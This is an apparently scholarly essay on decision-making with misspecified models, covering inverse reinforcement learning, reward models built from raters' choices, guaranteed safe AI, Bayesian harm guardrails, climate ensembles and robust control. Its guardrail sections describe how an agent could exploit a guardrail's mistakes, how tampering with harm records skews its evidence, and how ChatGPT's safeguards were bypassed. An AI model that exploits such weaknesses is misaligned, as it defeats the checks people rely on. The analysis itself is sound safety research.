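In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a program learns a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. An AI system could then pursue that reward on her behalf in situations she has never faced.

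Inferring reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with given preferences would act. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that people always take the best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes that they take better actions more often, with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how consistently they choose. A third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people earn reward while otherwise acting as randomly as they can.

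Suppose a woman uses a drinks machine every day. By taste alone, she would choose tea three times as often as coffee. But she tends to press the top button without looking, which multiplies the odds that she picks the drink there by nine. When coffee is at the top, the odds are 9 to 3 that she picks coffee. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would calculate from her choices that coffee is worth about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more to her than tea, when tea is actually worth about 1.1 more.

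| Drink at the top | How often she gets coffee | Program's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 75% | 75% |
| Tea | 4% | 75% |

As long as coffee stays at the top, the program predicts her choices perfectly, and more data will only strengthen its wrong conclusion about what she prefers. An assistant that relied on the program would bring her coffee every day.

Swapping the buttons could separate the habit from the preference. The odds of tea are 1 to 3 in one arrangement and 27 to 1 in the other, which fits a preference factor of 3 and a position factor of 9. But the data do not show that the position effect is a mistake. Perhaps she dislikes reaching for the lower button, and an assistant should take that into account. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program cannot learn both the reward function and the behavioural model from one data set just by favouring the simplest combination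 (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

### Values as latent variables

Steinhardt and Evans explain the general problem in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. Training improves a program's predictions of things it can observe, such as a person's actions. The person's values are a latent variable, a part of the model that nobody observes directly. Training therefore corrects a mistake about her values only if the mistake worsens the program's predictions of her actions.

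A program that infers what people want from their actions may be wrong about what they know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. The program may also be wrong about what people can do. If a man keeps resetting his passwords because he forgets them, a program that assumes he remembers them might infer that he enjoys resetting them.

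Steinhardt and Evans simulated a subtler case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, because the work is equally unpleasant every day and finishing early is slightly better. After Alice had waited six days, a program that modeled her as rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. Another program, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

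Long-term plans make mistakes about a person's values harder to detect. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth, a program that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly identifies her goal but makes small mistakes about her schedule on two of the days will be right only 98% of the time, so choosing between the programs by their accuracy would favour the one that is wrong about her values.

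One objection is that a program that modeled the goal correctly would predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point out that language models built around grammar had predicted text less well than models that ignored it. Their example is dated, since neural networks now predict text better than both, but the hundred-day calculation does not depend on it.

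### How wrong can a model of a person be?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in each behavioural model still allow an acceptable reward to be learned from unlimited data. Their weaker test requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

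The optimality model fails both tests if it contains any error. The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the habit at the drinks machine only doubled the odds of the top button, she would choose tea over coffee by 3 to 2. The program would correctly infer that she prefers tea but underestimate how strongly. Under the stricter test, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, and the maximal causal entropy model only about how much weight people give to randomness.

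None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what each action leads to. Suppose someone halves the value of anything a year away. She turns down a course that would cost her 1 today and be worth 1.5 in a year, because 0.75 is less than 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the course would be worth less than 1.11 in a year. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct factor to give a nearly correct reward, but their tests could detect only exact matches.

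In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured how far the learned reward is from the true one, with a distance of zero if the two rank all policies identically. They concluded that very mild misspecification of the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove a bad worst case. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any set of observations there could be a person whose true reward is very far from the one the program infers, however close the behavioural model is to the truth.

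The proof relies on a person who behaves oddly only in a very narrow range of actions. Suppose a program sees someone set a dial to 0.9 and infers that she likes high settings. People like her behave almost exactly as the program assumes, except that those who prefer low settings are strongly drawn to an extremely thin strip around 0.9. Because the strip is so thin, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between her behaviour and the model is tiny, but a setting of exactly 0.9 is strong evidence that she likes low settings. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because people would have to behave oddly at exactly the actions the program happened to observe.

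They also prove that under certain conditions the error is limited:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence compares the person's real behaviour with the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an observed action falls as the parameters move away from those that explain it best. For a given c, the limit on the average squared error is proportional to the divergence. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the limit is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in a single parameter.

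The main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better. Many kinds of bias satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not. The limit also helps only if the behavioural model is already fairly accurate. Given the woman's true preference, the program at the drinks machine would predict that she chooses coffee 25% of the time, when she actually chooses it 75% of the time. The divergence is 0.55, which is high enough for the theorem to allow a large mistake.

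Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then inferred the pad's position from a network trained to imitate the players. The inferred position became more accurate as Hong and colleagues gradually replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with the imitated behaviour. This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and every change made its behavioural model more accurate. Researchers who add one bias to a model of human choice cannot be sure that the change will improve the model.

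The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, but multiplying every reward by a thousand changes all the parameters without changing any decisions. Conversely, two reward functions with values close to zero can have almost the same parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. They admit this is a strong assumption, and Skalse and Abate say it is false in most real cases. Safety depends on what an AI system will do with the reward it has learned, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the resulting loss in an unknown environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

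### Human ratings

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a reward model to their choices. In the usual formula, the odds that a person chooses one answer over the other equal e raised to the difference in reward, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options.

The theorems about inverse reinforcement learning do not apply directly to learning from raters' comparisons, because they concern people who act in an environment over many steps. A rater makes a single choice, so nobody needs to guess her discount factor or long-term plans. Developers also decide which answers she compares, and can randomise their order to offset any habit of choosing the first.

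But raters may lack information, like the person at the closed café. Suppose they compare a correct but cautious answer with a wrong but confident one. In 30% of comparisons, they notice the mistake and choose the correct answer. In the rest, they choose the confident answer 80% of the time. The correct answer wins only 44% of all comparisons, so the reward model gives the wrong answer a higher score. More ratings of the same kind would make the scores more precise without correcting them. The problem is smaller when a program can check the answer, as with working code or a formal proof, because developers don't have to infer quality from people's choices.

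### Guaranteed safe AI

The second approach uses a model of the world to prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of potentially dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide them. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

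One AI safety proposal has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification in the world model. It supplies either a proof that the specification is met or an upper limit on the probability that it is not. Without a world model, the verifier could check the system's outputs but not their effects.

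The difficulty of building the world model depends on the task. If an AI system translates a program from one language into another, the world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. If the system designs DNA sequences, the model has to relate molecular structures to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a system for stabilising the climate, whose world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention. They rank world models on a scale, with trained simulators that nobody can inspect near the bottom, causal models audited by experts higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical laws higher still.

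The specification can also be wrong. Developers can easily specify that a machine must reject logins without the right password, but defining "harm" for a chatbot is much harder. If they try to learn the definition from people's behaviour, they face the problems of inverse reinforcement learning again.

### From the model to the world

Such a proof shows only that the AI system is safe in the world model. In the engineering terms used for Sleipner A, this is verification, and developers still have to validate the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In one type of attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps what the program wrote there, so the real machine can be vulnerable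 even if the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. If the chance of the model being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that it is at most one in a million would take about three million steps without an error, under the conditions in which the system will operate.

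A second, less convincing reply is that an accurate world model must be possible if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity. Such a system needs only a model that is accurate for its own plan, or feedback to correct its mistakes, whereas the verifier needs a model that covers every way the plan could do harm. Even if the system has an accurate model, people may not be able to extract it in a form they can audit.

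Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. This is an advantage over a long record of tests, whose assumptions usually go unstated.

Developers can reduce the gap by using a conservative model, which allows for more than is likely to happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by the set of things they might do, without predicting which they will do, and requiring the proof to hold for everything in the set. Suppose a hospital robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes a second to brake, covering half a metre. If its world model allows people to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, braking whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres ensures that the robot stops before anyone reaches it. But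 the robot will hardly move in a crowded corridor, and the proof does not cover a nurse who runs at 5 metres per second.

Another defence is a specification that requires the system to stay within conditions where the model is known to be accurate. Developers can also approve the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes with narrow devices, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even for these devices, a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone do not determine.

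Developers can also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a backup if they find any. A backup is necessary because simply switching the system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car at speed. The backup needs its own safety argument, based on weaker assumptions. Monitoring works best when errors are visible before they do damage, and it can't help if the first sign of an error is an irreversible accident. For example, a monitor that watched only the output of the adaptive controller that Rohrs and colleagues simulated would have given little warning of the controller's slower failure.

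Researchers are trying to combine learned models with formal guarantees. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic version of their world model as they learn, so that software can analyse it and detect departures from the specification. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned simplified world models with a measurable error. Measuring this error could help justify a value for ε, at least in conditions like those where it was measured. The proposal is a research programme rather than a finished method.

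*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) draws on 163 works to argue that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe. Errors in observation, memory, evaluation or carrying out actions can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they may persist when the system updates its model. The paper also identifies measurements that researchers still need in order to link a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

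### Cautious Bayesian prediction

A developer who does not know which world model is right could keep many candidate models and give special attention to the pessimistic ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea mathematically. The paper describes a guardrail that estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

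| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 4.2% chance of harm, which would be far too low if C were true. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm given by any theory it has kept, which is 2% when α is 0.1 and C is dropped, but 60% when α is 0.04 and C is kept.

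Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm will never exceed the reported chance, except with a small failure probability that the developer chooses. This guarantee requires α to be less than the failure probability multiplied by the initial probability of the true theory. If nobody included the true theory, its initial probability is zero, and no value of α is small enough.

If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior may concentrate on one that badly underestimates harm. Suppose an action causes harm once in a thousand times. One theory puts the chance at one in a million but is right about everything else. Its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.006 per observation. Another theory has the correct chance of harm but describes everyday events slightly less well, with a divergence of 0.01. With enough data, nearly all the probability goes to the first theory,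 and the guardrail eventually drops the second. Bengio and colleagues hope that theories covering only part of the world could make a completely correct theory unnecessary, but they list this as an open problem.

The guardrail was tested in a game with ten slot machines, in which a payout above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The average payouts followed one of 1,024 equally likely rules. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the rules. The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment does not show how the guardrail performs under misspecification. Even with the true rule included, guaranteeing a failure probability of 5% would have required α to be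 below 0.00005, a range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

Records of harm can also be wrong. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts harm and the other predicts recorded harm. No data can distinguish them while the records are accurate, but if someone tampers with the records, the data will favour the theory about recorded harm. A small enough α will probably keep both theories under consideration until then, so the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm.

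*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a possibly safer path called "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Giving it no goals would remove one source of danger, but its predictions would still depend on which theories it considers and how well it estimates their probabilities. Calculating those probabilities exactly is usually impractical, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the networks' mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that the guardrail would pass.

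## Acting well with a model known to be wrong

The cautious guardrail gives weight to pessimistic theories, but its guarantee fails if nobody thought of the true one. People often know they are in this position and have to act anyway. They can trust the model's forecasts less, compare it with other models, choose an action that works tolerably well even if the model is somewhat wrong, or rely on the model for only a few steps at a time. Each option has a drawback, even when the original model would have been good enough.

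### Discounting a forecast by judgement

Thompson and Smith's example of expert judgement was the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which in their account lowered the climate models' 90% probability to about two in three. The footnotes they cite, in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, mostly support this. The IPCC calculated the range that held the middle 90% of the model results, then judged that the real temperature would "likely" fall inside it. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the range for 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8°C above the average for 1986–2005. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, so two in three is a minimum rather than an estimate. But the IPCC chose not to write "very likely", which means at least 90%. Its next assessment, IPCC (2021), describes the earlier method as leaving 17% of the probability on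 each side of the range, which is how Thompson and Smith read it.

On that reading, a city whose defences would fail if warming exceeded 4.8°C faces a risk of about one in six, not the one in twenty implied by the models alone. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the real 90% range is about 1.8 to 5.6°C.

In *Long-term Climate Change*, the chapter behind the summary, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) explain the source of the discount. The transient climate response is how much the planet has warmed by the time a steady rise in carbon dioxide has doubled its concentration. The models' 90% range for it matched a range that other evidence, including observations, supported only as "likely". The discount therefore rested on evidence from outside the models, and not just on a general sense that models are imperfect.

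The discount did not extend to everything the models predict. For most variables other than global temperature, Collins and colleagues used the spread of the models only as an indication. The IPCC applied the same discount to sea level, and gave a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 in the highest scenario. A collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level above that range, but the IPCC concluded that there was too little evidence to put a probability on any particular higher level. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know about those higher levels. The 2021 assessment added a separate curve for ice-sheet instabilities, reaching 1.7 metres by 2100, but with low confidence and no probability.

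The 2021 assessment kept the discount as its default for a new generation of models, but for global temperature it combined two estimates instead. The first was the models' projections, adjusted to agree with the warming observed so far. The second came from a very simple model of the planet's energy balance, whose sensitivity to carbon dioxide was based on several lines of evidence.

| High-emissions scenario, 2081–2100 | Range of warming | Probability given to it |
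|---|---|---|
| 2013 assessment | 2.6 to 4.8°C | At least 66% |
| 2021, models alone | 2.7 to 5.7°C | At least 66%, by the default rule |
| 2021, combined evidence | 2.4 to 4.8°C | 90% |

The 2021 figures are relative to 1995–2014 and are based on a slightly different scenario. The final range is narrower than the range from the models alone because some of the new models warm faster than the other evidence supports. A fixed rule of trusting the models less could not have made this correction, since it can only lower the probability assigned to a range, not move the range. The IPCC adds that the faster warming is very unlikely but not impossible.

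Judgement of this kind requires few resources, but it depends on experts who understand the model, and nobody can test it before the outcome is known. Thompson and Smith expect experts to do best with models of intermediate complexity, which are easier to assess than the most detailed ones.

### What several models add

An ensemble of starting points represents uncertainty about the state of a system. Thompson and Smith object to representing uncertainty about the equations in the same way, by running many models and treating the share of them that gives a result as its probability. They argue, much as Frigg and colleagues did, that there is no obvious way to sample the possible equations.

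Climate science gives more practical reasons for doubt. Collins and colleagues used whichever models research groups had chosen to submit. Some shared code or whole components, and they differed in how many processes they included. Almost all left out nitrate particles, which cool the planet and which scientists expected to increase substantially. The average of the models therefore tended to understate the cooling from particles, and adding another model of the same kind would not have revealed this.

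Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with a standard deviation of 1, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The predictions of ten such models will have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging them nearly removes the individual errors but leaves the shared error, so a 90% range calculated from the spread of the predictions will contain the truth only about 58% of the time.

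How much shared components matter depends on the quantity being predicted. The IPCC reports that giving less weight to models with shared components changed the projected global temperature by much less than 0.1°C, but substantially affected how far the models seemed to agree about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Some studies have also found that ensembles behave like well-calibrated forecasts for certain large-scale quantities. In those cases, there is reason to place some trust in the spread because it has been compared with observations, not because there are many models.

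It is also hard to improve an ensemble by keeping only the models that reproduce the past. The 2013 IPCC assessment selected models this way for Arctic sea ice. Later work showed that chance variations in the ice had affected the selection, because a poor model can match an unusual run of years by luck while a good one misses it.

Researchers can also vary the parameters of one model, which is more systematic. But this does not change the form of the equations, and Collins and colleagues note that the resulting distribution of outcomes can differ from that of an ensemble of separate models. Disagreement within either kind of ensemble is good evidence that the answer is uncertain, but the models may agree only because they share a fault.

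### Choosing for the worst case

A decision-maker can also keep a single model and prefer actions that would still do reasonably well if it were somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach from control engineering into economics, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), and related work. They imagine an opponent who may replace the model's probabilities with worse ones but pays a penalty for departing from the model. The value of an action is the lowest result the opponent can achieve:

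value = minimum over p of [average payoff under p + θ × KL(p, model)]

Here KL(p, model) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from p. A large θ heavily penalizes the opponent for departing from the model, and so represents confidence in the model. The opponent does best by multiplying the model's probability of each outcome by e^(−payoff/θ) and rescaling, which makes bad outcomes more probable.

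Suppose a grower must choose between tomatoes and potatoes. Tomatoes earn £100,000 in a year without a late frost and lose £100,000 in a year with one. Potatoes earn £60,000 either way. Her model gives a late frost a 10% chance, so it predicts that tomatoes will earn £80,000 on average, £20,000 more than potatoes.

| θ (thousands of pounds) | Chance of frost chosen by the opponent | Value of tomatoes | Value of potatoes | Choice |
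|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the model | 10% | £80,000 | £60,000 | Tomatoes |
| 1,000 | 12% | £78,000 | £60,000 | Tomatoes |
| 200 | 23% | £68,000 | £60,000 | Tomatoes |
| 100 | 45% | £51,000 | £60,000 | Potatoes |

The choice changes when θ falls below about 133. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing a reasonable θ by asking how easily past data could distinguish the opponent's probabilities from the model's. With 20 years of frost records, the grower would confuse a 10% chance with a 23% chance about one time in five, so she can't dismiss the third row. She could tell 10% from 45% much more reliably, which makes the fourth row look too cautious. If frost really has a 10% chance, choosing potatoes costs her £20,000 a year on average, or a quarter of what she could have earned.

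The penalty also excludes errors about events to which the model gives zero probability. Any distribution that gives such an event positive probability has infinite divergence from the model, so the opponent never chooses it. If a grower's model omits potato blight, lowering θ by any amount will only make her favor potatoes more.

Hansen later wrote *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci. It separates doubt about which of several models is best from doubt about whether any of them is right. Suppose a second forecaster gives frost a 15% chance. If the grower trusts that one of the two forecasts is correct, tomatoes are worth at least £70,000 and she plants them. If she uses only the first forecast but doubts it, with θ at 200, she also plants tomatoes. If she has both doubts, the opponent starts from 15% and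 raises the chance of frost, the value of tomatoes falls to about £54,000, and she plants potatoes. Someone who allows for only one kind of doubt can therefore be less cautious than she intends.

Robust Markov decision processes extend worst-case choice to plans with many steps. The planner replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values and assumes the least favourable. Suppose a machine earns £1 a minute in slow mode, where it never breaks, and £2 in fast mode, where the model gives it a 0.5% chance of breaking permanently each minute. With an effective horizon of 100 minutes, fast mode is worth £134 and slow mode £100. If the chance of breaking could be as high as 2%, fast mode could be worth as little as £67, so the robust planner chooses slow mode.

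In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that planning for the worst case within a set of possible models is hardly more difficult than ordinary planning if the planner may take the worst case independently for every state and action. Treating the worst cases as independent can make plans much too cautious. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges and exactly one, nobody knows which, has a 10% chance of collapsing. The risk of the journey is 10%, but a planner that takes the worst case at each bridge separately will calculate about 65%, as though all ten were weak. Like small-gain certificates in control engineering, the method also requires someone to supply limits on the model's error.

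### Relying on a learned model for less

Programs that learn a model from data seldom have known limits on the model's error, so researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly tried to keep the program away from the model's worst predictions. One way is to predict only a few steps ahead, for the reasons behind the safe horizon. Michael Janner and colleagues took this approach with MBPO, a method they introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The program collects real experience, picks states from it at random, uses the model to simulate a few steps from each, and learns from the simulated steps. Because the starting states are spread over the whole task, the program can practise every stage without relying on a long prediction.

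In a test by Janner and colleagues (2019), a simulated four-legged robot trained using a model learned as much from 300,000 steps in its environment as one trained with a leading model-free method learned from three million. Their worst-case analysis, however, implied that it was best not to use the model at all. The analysis supported short predictions only when it included measurements of how accurate the model was for new policies.

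A program that must learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out, needs another defence. Two methods from 2020 train several networks on the same recordings and treat differences between the networks, or their own estimates of uncertainty, as a sign that data are thin. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated attempt with a heavy penalty when the networks disagree too much about an action. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, reduces the reward by an amount that grows with the networks' uncertainty. Both matched or beat most earlier methods on standard tests. Under suitable assumptions, a policy will do roughly as well in reality as the pessimistic model predicts, or better, whereas policies chosen using an ordinary model usually do worse than it predicts.

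However, a program may reject an excellent action only because no one recorded it. The networks also learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake, as the climate models did about nitrates.

Pessimism may also work for a reason other than the one its inventors gave. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Anya Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in several of these methods with a perfect one. The methods failed completely, though they should have improved if model error had been the main problem. Short imagined sequences end in states from which the program never practises, so its estimates of their value are never corrected, and it learns to seek out states it overrates. The penalties had been hiding this fault as well as the model's errors. Shortening predictions therefore removes some error but makes the program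 rely more on an estimate of what happens afterwards, which may also be wrong.

Short predictions are still in use. The third version of Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings while predicting only 15 steps ahead. Later that year, Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings, though it succeeded in only a small share of attempts. Learned models have become useful for much harder tasks, but these results come from games and simulators, where a failed attempt does no harm.

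Frequent replanning also limits the damage from a wrong model. Each new plan starts from what the program has just observed, so errors in predicting its own position do not build up. This is a form of feedback that uses a model, and it takes computing time. Replanning does not help if the model is wrong about the options in the same way every time. The program that pushed a T-shaped block replanned after every action, but when its training data was narrow, it did much worse with planning than without.

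A designer who has a simulator can vary it instead. Suppose the operator at the valve practises on a simulator in which each turn adds exactly 1 litre a minute. The best rule on that simulator is to correct the whole error at once, but on a real valve that adds 2.5 litres a turn, the error would grow by half every minute. If she practises on simulators that add anything from 0.5 to 2.5 litres a turn, the safest rule is to make two-thirds of a turn per litre of error, which removes at least a third of the error every minute on all of them. This rule corrects the error more slowly than the first one on a valve that does add 1 litre a turn. If the real meter also reads a minute late, a delay that none of the simulators included, her new rule fails on any valve that adds more than 1.5 litres a turn.

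In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a program in simulators, varying properties such as friction and cube size more widely as the program improved. After roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, the program completed 60% of easier scrambles and 20% of the hardest with a real hand. It also coped with some disturbances absent from the simulators, such as a rubber glove on the hand. Varying the simulators can therefore prepare a program for conditions the designer didn't include, but this isn't guaranteed.

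### The regress argument

These methods invite a general objection, which runs as follows:

1. Every guarantee covers some set of possible worlds.
2. Somebody chose that set, using beliefs about what is possible.
3. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the real world may lie outside the set.

Choosing a larger set only repeats the problem, and a set that excludes nothing makes the guarantee worthless. If the grower allows for any chance of frost and any chance of blight, both crops can fail completely, so the worst case gives her no reason to prefer either.

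The argument correctly shows that every guarantee of good results is conditional, but not that all guarantees are equally doubtful. With an up-to-date meter, the operator at the valve needed to know only the direction of the response and an upper limit on its size, which are much easier to check than the exact response she needed in open loop. The argument leaves open how weak the beliefs can become before the guarantee stops being useful, and three lines of work test this.

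### Guarantees without a true model

No-regret learning appears to escape the first premise. James Hannan proved an early result of this kind in 1957. The learner has a fixed list of advisers, which may be models, rules or people, and follows one of them in each round. She starts with equal weights, lowers the weight of each adviser according to how badly its advice would have done, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. With N advisers and T rounds, her expected total loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

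(range of losses in one round) × √(T ln N / 2)

This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose in advance, and it does not require any adviser to be right. Like SafeBayes, the method aims for the best available candidate, but it needs no assumption about how the data arise.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the advisers, so if they are all terrible, the learner will be roughly as terrible as the least bad of them. The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful until there have been many harvests. Suppose one of the grower's advisers always recommends tomatoes and the other always recommends potatoes. Over 50 harvests, the formula allows for a shortfall of nearly £17,000 a year compared with following the better adviser, which is almost as much as the whole difference between the crops under her original model. Over 5,000 harvests, the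 allowed shortfall drops to £1,700 a year.

The comparison also takes the outcomes as given, which is misleading if they depend on what the learner did. The bus company that kept cutting its fleet ends up with no buses and no passengers. Judged by the earnings it then observes, no other number of buses would have done better, so it has no regret, even though a larger fleet would have made a profit. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari showed in 2012 that no method can keep regret low in every environment if regret counts these effects and the environment can respond to the learner's whole history. The first choice might permanently determine whether later outcomes are good or bad, and the learner can't know beforehand which choice leads to the good ones.

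No-regret learning covers all sequences of outcomes, but someone still has to choose the advisers and assume either that past choices do not affect later outcomes or that mistakes can be undone. The regress argument therefore applies to that choice and that assumption.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but allows it to be an incomplete description of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe, so an agent smaller than its world cannot represent the true one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can specify some features of the world and leave others open. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability, values a policy under each hypothesis by its worst expected outcome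 across the distributions in the set, and averages those values, weighted by the prior.

Suppose a machine prints a long series of digits. Every second digit is 0, and the others follow a rule too complicated for the agent to store. The agent may bet £1 on the next digit and get back £1.50 if it is right. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the complicated digits, and if all its hypotheses are wrong, it may confidently lose money on them. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" is true and leaves the other digits unspecified. An agent that has learned to rely on it bets on every second digit and declines the other bets, because in the worst case it would lose them all.

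*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how much such a learner can lose while it finds out which set applies, even if an opponent chooses freely within the set at every step. Losses are measured against the best result that the right set guarantees, not the best result possible in the actual world, so an agent may miss gains that a luckier guess about the world would have brought. The results so far are mostly theorems, and the calculations are hard for large problems.

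This partly answers the regress. The world must still belong to one of the sets, and the guarantee no longer holds if the machine prints a 7 where the hypothesis requires a 0. But a claim about every second digit is much more likely to be true than a complete theory of the machine. Bengio and colleagues hoped that this kind of theory might make a cautious guardrail possible without a full description of the world.

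### Measuring instead of assuming

One can often avoid choosing a set by measuring how well a method works. Suppose a forecaster has issued 400 ranges, each meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, and 270 of them did. If the cases are independent, the real rate is probably between 63% and 72%. The forecaster can then report that the ranges contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time, without knowing what is wrong with the model. In 2013 the IPCC made the same reduction for its temperature range, but based it on judgement rather than a count.

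Thompson and Smith used forecasts this way with the START Network, a group of aid organisations that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, the forecasts were reliable enough several days ahead for aid workers to act on them. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect to find that forecasts carry almost no information. They consider that useful to know too, because decision-makers can then set the forecast aside and spend the 72 hours on social and practical considerations.

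The regress argument still partly applies to measurement, because anyone who relies on the count assumes that the next case will resemble the last 400. That is a weaker assumption than a complete model, and a person can watch for signs that it no longer holds. Measurement can't help evaluate an action until someone has tried it.

Testing a model can involve little loss. Suppose the manager with the small-lake model gave up her yearly catch of 6.4 tons for three years. Her model would predict that the stock would grow from 20 tons to 36, but she would find 43. If the model had been right, she could have caught the 16 extra tons afterwards, losing only about three tons of fish overall. Pressing a red button to find out whether it will break a machine for good is different, because the machine can't be recovered if it does.
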